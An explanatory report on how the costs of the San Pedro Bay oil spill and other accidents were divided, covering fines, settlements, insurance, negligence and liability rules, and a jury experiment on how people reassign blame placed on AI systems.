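Many parties paid for the San Pedro Bay spill. Amplify Energy, which owned the pipeline, puts its costs at about $202.4 million, including the clean-up, some legal fees and $12.4 million in fines and penalties (about 6% of the total).

Amplify and two subsidiaries pleaded guilty to negligently discharging oil. In September 2022, a federal court fined them $7.1 million and put them on probation for four years. They also had to repay about $5.8 million to the Coast Guard and a federal pollution fund. Some of the conditions dealt with what had gone wrong that night, such as having to report every leak alarm to regulators and hire a response contractor that could find oil in the dark.

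The US pipeline regulator, PHMSA, proposed another $3.39 million in civil penalties in its *Notice of Probable Violation* (2023). About 81% was for not following written operating and emergency procedures and for not reviewing false alarms and silenced sensors monthly. Only $50,200 was for reporting the spill late.

Amplify agreed to pay $50 million to fishing businesses, property owners and waterfront tourism businesses that sued for their losses, according to *Federal Judge Approves $50M Class Action Settlement with Amplify Energy* (2023), a statement from the plaintiffs' lawyers, Lieff Cabraser. Fishing businesses were to get $34 million, property owners $9 million and tourism businesses $7 million. Amplify's insurance was to fund the settlement, according to Hart Energy's *Amplify Energy Reaches Settlement Terms Southern California Pipeline Civil Litigation* (2022). Insurance Journal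 (2022) reported that Amplify also paid Orange County $956,352 for the cost of dealing with the spill.

The companies behind the two ships that had dragged their anchors across the pipe agreed to pay the same claimants another $45 million, according to Lieff Cabraser's *Tentative Resolution in Orange County Oil Spill Litigation* (2023). They also agreed to pay Amplify $96.5 million, of which Amplify Energy (2023) expected to keep about $85 million. That deal covered claims by Amplify's insurers. Under subrogation, an insurer that has paid for a loss can usually take over the policyholder's claim against whoever caused it.

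Because the parties settled, no court decided how much of the loss was the ships' fault. Amplify's chief executive called the spill "preventable" when he announced the deal. The Maritime Executive's *COSCO and MSC Agree to Pay $96.5M to Settle Oil Spill Lawsuit* quotes a statement calling Amplify's negligence the "true cause". Both sides had a reasonable argument, because an anchor had damaged the pipe and the restarts had made the spill larger.

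Amplify's final loss was much smaller than its stated costs, because it expected to keep money from the shipping companies equal to 42% of those costs, before counting any insurance. But it also lost the use of the pipeline, which was still shut 18 months after the spill. At the line's normal flow and the earlier assumed price of $100 a barrel, the shutdown delayed the sale of more than $200 million worth of oil. A precautionary stop on the night of the first alarm would have delayed the sale of $230,000 worth. The damaged pipe needed repairs anyway, so stopping promptly would not have avoided the whole shutdown.

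The public is still waiting for some of its money. In NOAA's *Assessment Claim for the Pipeline P00547 Oil Spill Incident* (2026), the US ocean agency and its Californian partners asked the federal pollution fund for $4.07 million after Amplify missed a 90-day deadline to pay them. The company had reimbursed most of their earlier costs. The claim covers only assessing the harm to wildlife, habitats and recreation and planning how to make up for it. The restoration itself, which might include rebuilding dunes at Huntington State Beach, will cost extra. More than four years after the spill, the agencies had not published a draft restoration plan.

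### What the other accidents cost

The clean-up at Marshall had cost more than $767 million by July 2012 and was still going on, according to the NTSB. That is about $900 for each gallon spilled. Courthouse News' *Dragging anchors, lack of training led to 2021 SoCal oil spill* reports that the San Pedro Bay clean-up cost $160 million. That is about $6,500 a gallon. So an operator can't assume that a small leak will be cheap to clean up, especially near popular beaches.

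Penalties don't rise in line with the size of a spill either. In January 2026, the U.S. Department of Transportation announced a proposed penalty of $9,622,054 against Panther Operating Company over the Main Pass spill. S&P Global (2026) reports that it was the largest ever proposed in a pipeline safety case. It comes to less than $9 a gallon, compared with about $137 a gallon for the penalty PHMSA proposed over the San Pedro Bay spill. The regulator sets penalties for each violation, and the law caps the total for a related series, which was about $2.25 million for the San Pedro Bay violations in October 2021.

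| Case | Loss | Who paid or was liable | What stayed with victims or the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Marshall** | Over $767 million for clean-up by July 2012 | Enbridge, as owner | About 320 people reported symptoms, and some residents left their homes |
| **San Pedro Bay** | About $202.4 million in costs to the owner, plus losses to local businesses | Amplify, its insurers and the shipping companies | $4.07 million claimed from a federal fund, with restoration still to come |
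| **Main Pass** | About 1.1 million gallons of oil released | $9.6 million penalty proposed against Panther | Any harm that a penalty doesn't repair |
| **Brumadinho** | 270 people dead or missing | Vale, as owner | The deaths themselves |
| **Wivenhoe** | Flooded homes and businesses | SunWater and Queensland settled, but Seqwater won its appeal | Whatever share Seqwater would have paid |
| **Fukushima** | Evacuees' losses, and the damage to TEPCO | TEPCO, without proof of fault | Losses that no settlement or judgment covered |

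The flooded households near Brisbane had to prove negligence, but the Fukushima evacuees did not, because their claims fell under strict liability. Under that rule, victims can receive compensation even if the forecast was too weak to justify closing the plant.

The Fukushima shareholders' case also shows the limits of making individuals pay. In 2022 a court ordered four former executives to pay ¥13.3 trillion, or more than ¥3 trillion each if shared equally. No executive has that much money, so nearly all of the loss would have stayed with the company even if the judgment had survived the appeal.

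### Who pays for a needless stop

A false alarm also costs money, but the losses are often small and spread among many people. In an evacuation, for example, residents lose wages and shops lose customers.

Someone injured by a sudden stop, like the shop worker on the escalator, may be able to sue. A customer who has lost only money usually has to rely on a contract. Some supply contracts excuse a late delivery if the owner stopped for safety, so the refinery bears its own loss. Others make the owner pay for the delay, which gives the owner a reason to keep pumping.

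Insurance helps less with a false alarm than with a real leak. Policies for lost production usually pay only if the insured property has been damaged. Amplify had such a policy, but an ordinary one would not pay for a one-night shutdown that turned up no leak. The owner of the invented pipeline would have to bear the $200,000 loss itself.

A regulator that controls a network company's prices can let the company recover the cost of precautionary outages from customers. Each customer then pays a little for a safer network, but the company has less reason to avoid unnecessary outages. Governments sometimes pay for precautions directly, as Italy offered to do for families who moved away from Vesuvius, but that offer would not cover a temporary evacuation for an eruption that never came.

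### How the law divides a loss

Employers normally have to pay for harm that their staff negligently cause at work, so an owner usually has to pay for an operator's negligent mistake even if her managers did nothing wrong. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), who studied how people divide fault when AI is involved, describe a Pennsylvania example, *Spencer v. Johnson*. The jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two and treated the employer as 64% at fault.

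Victims can lose some or all of their compensation if they contributed to their own harm. Suppose a resident ignores an evacuation order and suffers an injury worth $100,000, and a jury decides she was 20% at fault. She receives $80,000 under comparative negligence, but nothing under the older rule of contributory negligence. Many US states use a compromise in which victims receive nothing only if their share of the fault reaches about half.

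When several companies are at fault, the amount a victim can recover may depend on whether each company has to pay only its own share. Suppose a leak ruins a farmer's crops, worth $1 million. A jury puts 50% of the fault on the pipeline's owner, 40% on an inspection contractor and 10% on the supplier of the leak detector, but the contractor is bankrupt. Under proportionate liability, the farmer can recover only $600,000. Under joint and several liability, the farmer can demand the full $1 million from either the owner or the supplier, even though the supplier was only 10% at fault.

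Some legal systems divide a bankrupt company's share of the damages among the other liable parties. Nguyen and colleagues found that US courts and statutes usually do this in proportion to fault. Under that rule, the owner would pay about $833,000 and the supplier about $167,000.

Some states that generally prefer proportionate liability make an exception for pollution. Nevada keeps joint and several liability for spills of toxic or hazardous substances, and Oregon has a similar exception for some environmental violations. The exceptions protect neighbours, who can't check in advance whether every company working on a pipeline could pay for a spill.

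The owner and the supplier can also divide the risk between themselves by contract. Nguyen and colleagues point out that companies that develop and deploy AI models can usually negotiate this. Suppliers often limit their liability to the price of the product, or exclude customers' lost profits. If an owner paid $500,000 for a detector and the contract capped the supplier's liability at that price, the owner could recover at most 1% of a $50 million loss from the supplier. The cap would not normally bind the farmer, who never signed the contract.

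### Does the blame land on the nearest person?

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the way the human closest to an automated system can take too much of the blame when it fails. That person may be held mainly responsible for something they had little control over. The term comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In her metaphor, the human takes the impact and protects the system.

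These accidents don't support that idea as a description of who pays. The San Pedro Bay indictment charged three companies and no individuals. PHMSA found that the man replacing a sick night operator was not qualified for the job, but it proposed the penalty for the company, for failing to make sure its staff were qualified. The Wivenhoe flood victims sued the engineers' employers. The Fukushima criminal case was against executives, not control room staff.

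Investigators sometimes deliberately look beyond the operator. When the NTSB discussed the San Pedro Bay spill, its chair, Jennifer Homendy, quoted an expert's description of human error as "a system that needs to be redesigned", according to Courthouse News. She compared the spill with earlier ones in which poorly trained staff let oil escape while they tried to understand the alarms.

But claimants go after whoever can pay, so who ends up paying is a biased measure of whom people blame. An operator may lose her job, her reputation or her peace of mind without appearing in any settlement. The indictment and the penalty notice concern companies, so they don't show whether Amplify disciplined anyone. The experiments with radiologists suggest that people can heavily blame an individual who got something wrong that a machine got right.

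The pipeline accidents are also a weak test of Elish's idea because the operators had control. They could have stopped the pumps and left them off. A better test would be an accident in which an AI system acted too quickly for anyone to intervene, or in which the operator had only one option, as some participants in the drone experiment did. Elish's term would fit if investigators still blamed the person at the controls.

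### When people blame the AI itself

Nguyen and colleagues tested how people reassign the blame they want to place on an AI system. They recruited 199 US adults online to act as jurors. Each juror read two of four stories, about a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost data. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the AI system, its user and the company providing it (the deployer). They then learned that an AI system can't be legally at fault and divided the fault again without it.

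Of the 190 people who passed both attention checks, 69 (36%) put some of the fault on the AI in at least one story. They did this much more often in the two stories where the deployer had helped to cause the harm, the leaked manuscript (40%) and the lost data (37%), than in the kidnapping (16%) or the weight-loss plan (10%).

When people had to reassign this blame, they often didn't give all of it to the deployer. Three participants had divided the fault for the leaked manuscript in the same way but revised their divisions differently.

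| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All three at first** | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| **One participant's revision** | 10% | 55% | 35% | n/a |
| **Another's revision** | 12% | 47% | 41% | n/a |
| **A third's revision** | 25% | 30% | 45% | n/a |

The participant who chose 55% for the deployer, the company behind the AI, gave it all of the AI's blame. The one who chose 47% raised everyone's share in proportion. The one who chose 30% lowered the deployer's share and raised the victim's and the user's by more than that.

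How common this "blame leakage" is depends on which revisions count. Nguyen and colleagues found that the victim's or the user's share of the blame rose noticeably in 71 of the 97 answers that originally blamed the AI (73%). That count includes people who scaled up all the shares, and it rests on the view that all of the AI's blame belongs to the deployer, which is as much a moral choice as a factual one. The victim's or the user's share rose by more than scaling would produce in only 26 of the 95 answers where the comparison was possible (27%). The lower figure is better evidence that people were shifting blame away from the deployer.

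None of the stories concerned infrastructure. The closest to an override was the story about a weight-loss plan. One participant's comments suggest that the AI had recommended seeing a doctor and the victim had not done so. After ruling out the AI, participants assigned the victim 64% of the fault on average, while the researchers had designed the story to suggest about 50%. The victim also had existing kidney problems, so the ignored advice may not explain the difference.

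In a control room, the user would be the operator, and her employer, the infrastructure's owner, would normally pay her share of the compensation. If jurors shifted blame for bad advice from an outside supplier's AI model to the operator who followed it, the supplier would pay less and the owner more. Neighbours would still receive their compensation if the owner could afford it. They would lose compensation if jurors shifted the blame to them instead, for example because they had been slow to leave their homes.

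Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and people who deploy or use generative AI carelessly, so that victims can claim from whichever of them can pay. One objection is that jurors might invent some fault for a rich company to make sure the victim is paid. The experiment gives some reassurance, because only 10 of 258 answers moved across the critical line when participants learned about rules under which a small change in fault could greatly change the payment, compared with 3 of 131 among those who hadn't. The proposal wouldn't help when blame moves only to the victim, as it did in 23 of the 97 answers.

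### Product liability in Europe

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products released from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them.

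The directive protects individuals rather than businesses. It covers death, injury and damage to private property, but not damage to property used only for business. A villager could claim under it for a house ruined by oil, but the pipeline's owner couldn't claim for the damaged pipeline, nor the refinery for lost supply. The directive therefore gives suppliers little reason to worry about false alarms that only stop production.

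Overrides make these claims harder to assess. If an AI model correctly recommended a shutdown and the operator refused, the product worked, so the villager would normally have to claim against the owner. The case against the supplier would be stronger if the model had wrongly advised the operator to keep pumping. If a detector had given thousands of false alarms, a lawyer could argue that it was defective even if it sounded for the real leak, because nobody could reasonably be expected to believe it.

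In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for cases where the victim has to prove fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a company's fault had led to the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. A neighbour who blames an owner for ignoring an AI model's warning must therefore rely on national law, and may have trouble getting the logs of the model's recommendations.

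A Colorado law passed in 2026 divides liability between the developers and deployers of automated decision systems according to how much each was at fault. It covers discrimination claims, not pipeline leaks or power cuts.

### Where the loss should fall

The case for making the owner pay is that the owner controls most of what affects the decision. It sets the shutdown rules, hires and trains the operators, chooses the detector and decides whether to reprimand someone for a needless shutdown. It can also buy insurance and spread the cost among its customers. An owner that pays for all the damage also has a reason to use the 0.4% threshold, which is based on everyone's losses.

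Nguyen and colleagues add an argument for the employer's rule where AI does work that a person used to do. A company has to pay for its employees' mistakes. If it didn't have to pay for the mistakes of an AI model doing the same job, it could reduce its liability by replacing employees with the model.

Insurance and supply contracts can undo much of the incentive for owners. Suppose the owner of the invented pipeline is liable for the full $50 million but has insurance that covers everything above $1 million. The owner would also owe the refinery $1 million for a late delivery.

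| The owner's position | Cost of a needless stop | Cost of a missed leak | It stops if the chance of a leak is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No insurance, no delivery penalty** | $0.2 million | $50 million | 0.4% |
| **Delivery penalty only** | $1.2 million | $50 million | 2.3% |
| **Insurance only** | $0.2 million | $1 million | 16.7% |
| **Insurance and delivery penalty** | $1.2 million | $1 million | 54.5% |
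| **Insurance that also refunds three-quarters of a needless stop** | $0.05 million | $1 million | 4.8% |

After an alarm with an 8.7% chance of being true, the owner with insurance alone would save money on average by carrying on. In practice, an insured owner would still risk fines, higher premiums and a long shutdown, so the real threshold would be lower than 16.7%. Even so, the insurer has a good reason to pay for precautionary stops, because each stop in the last row costs it $150,000, while each ignored alarm costs it about $4.3 million on average. The insurer shouldn't refund the whole cost of a stop, because the owner would then have no financial reason to check anything before stopping.

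Customers can help by agreeing beforehand not to charge for delays when the owner shuts down the pipeline under a written leak rule. A refinery that agreed to this would have to store more oil or accept an occasional shortage. It might also want to see the alarm records, to check that the owner wasn't using the rule to excuse ordinary breakdowns.

Making the supplier pay would give it a reason to build a better detector, and the supplier usually knows more than the owner about how the software fails. But if it had to pay for missed leaks and not for false alarms, the cheapest response might be to make the detector more sensitive. If this raised the detection rate from 95% to 99% but the false alarm rate from 1% to 5%, the detector would sound almost five times as often, and only about 2% of its alarms would be true, down from 8.7%. Operators would probably take the alarms less seriously,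 and the supplier could still say after an accident that its product had given a warning. To balance this, a contract could also make the supplier pay for false alarms above an agreed rate.

Suppliers also have an argument for limiting their liability. A $500,000 detector may protect a pipeline that could cause $50 million of damage, and the supplier doesn't control the operators' training or the decision to restart. A supplier that had to pay for every spill might charge much more for the detector or refuse to sell it to the owners who most needed it. Capping liability at several times the price would still give the supplier a reason to fix known faults, without making it the pipeline's main insurer.

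The case for making the operator pay is weaker. It might discourage recklessness, such as switching off an alarm to avoid the noise. But she couldn't cover the damage from a major spill, so the neighbours would gain almost nothing. Fear of paying would also encourage defensive decisions and records. If the owner disciplines her only when she breaks a clear rule or hides what she did, she can stop the line without fear of punishment if the alarm turns out to be false.
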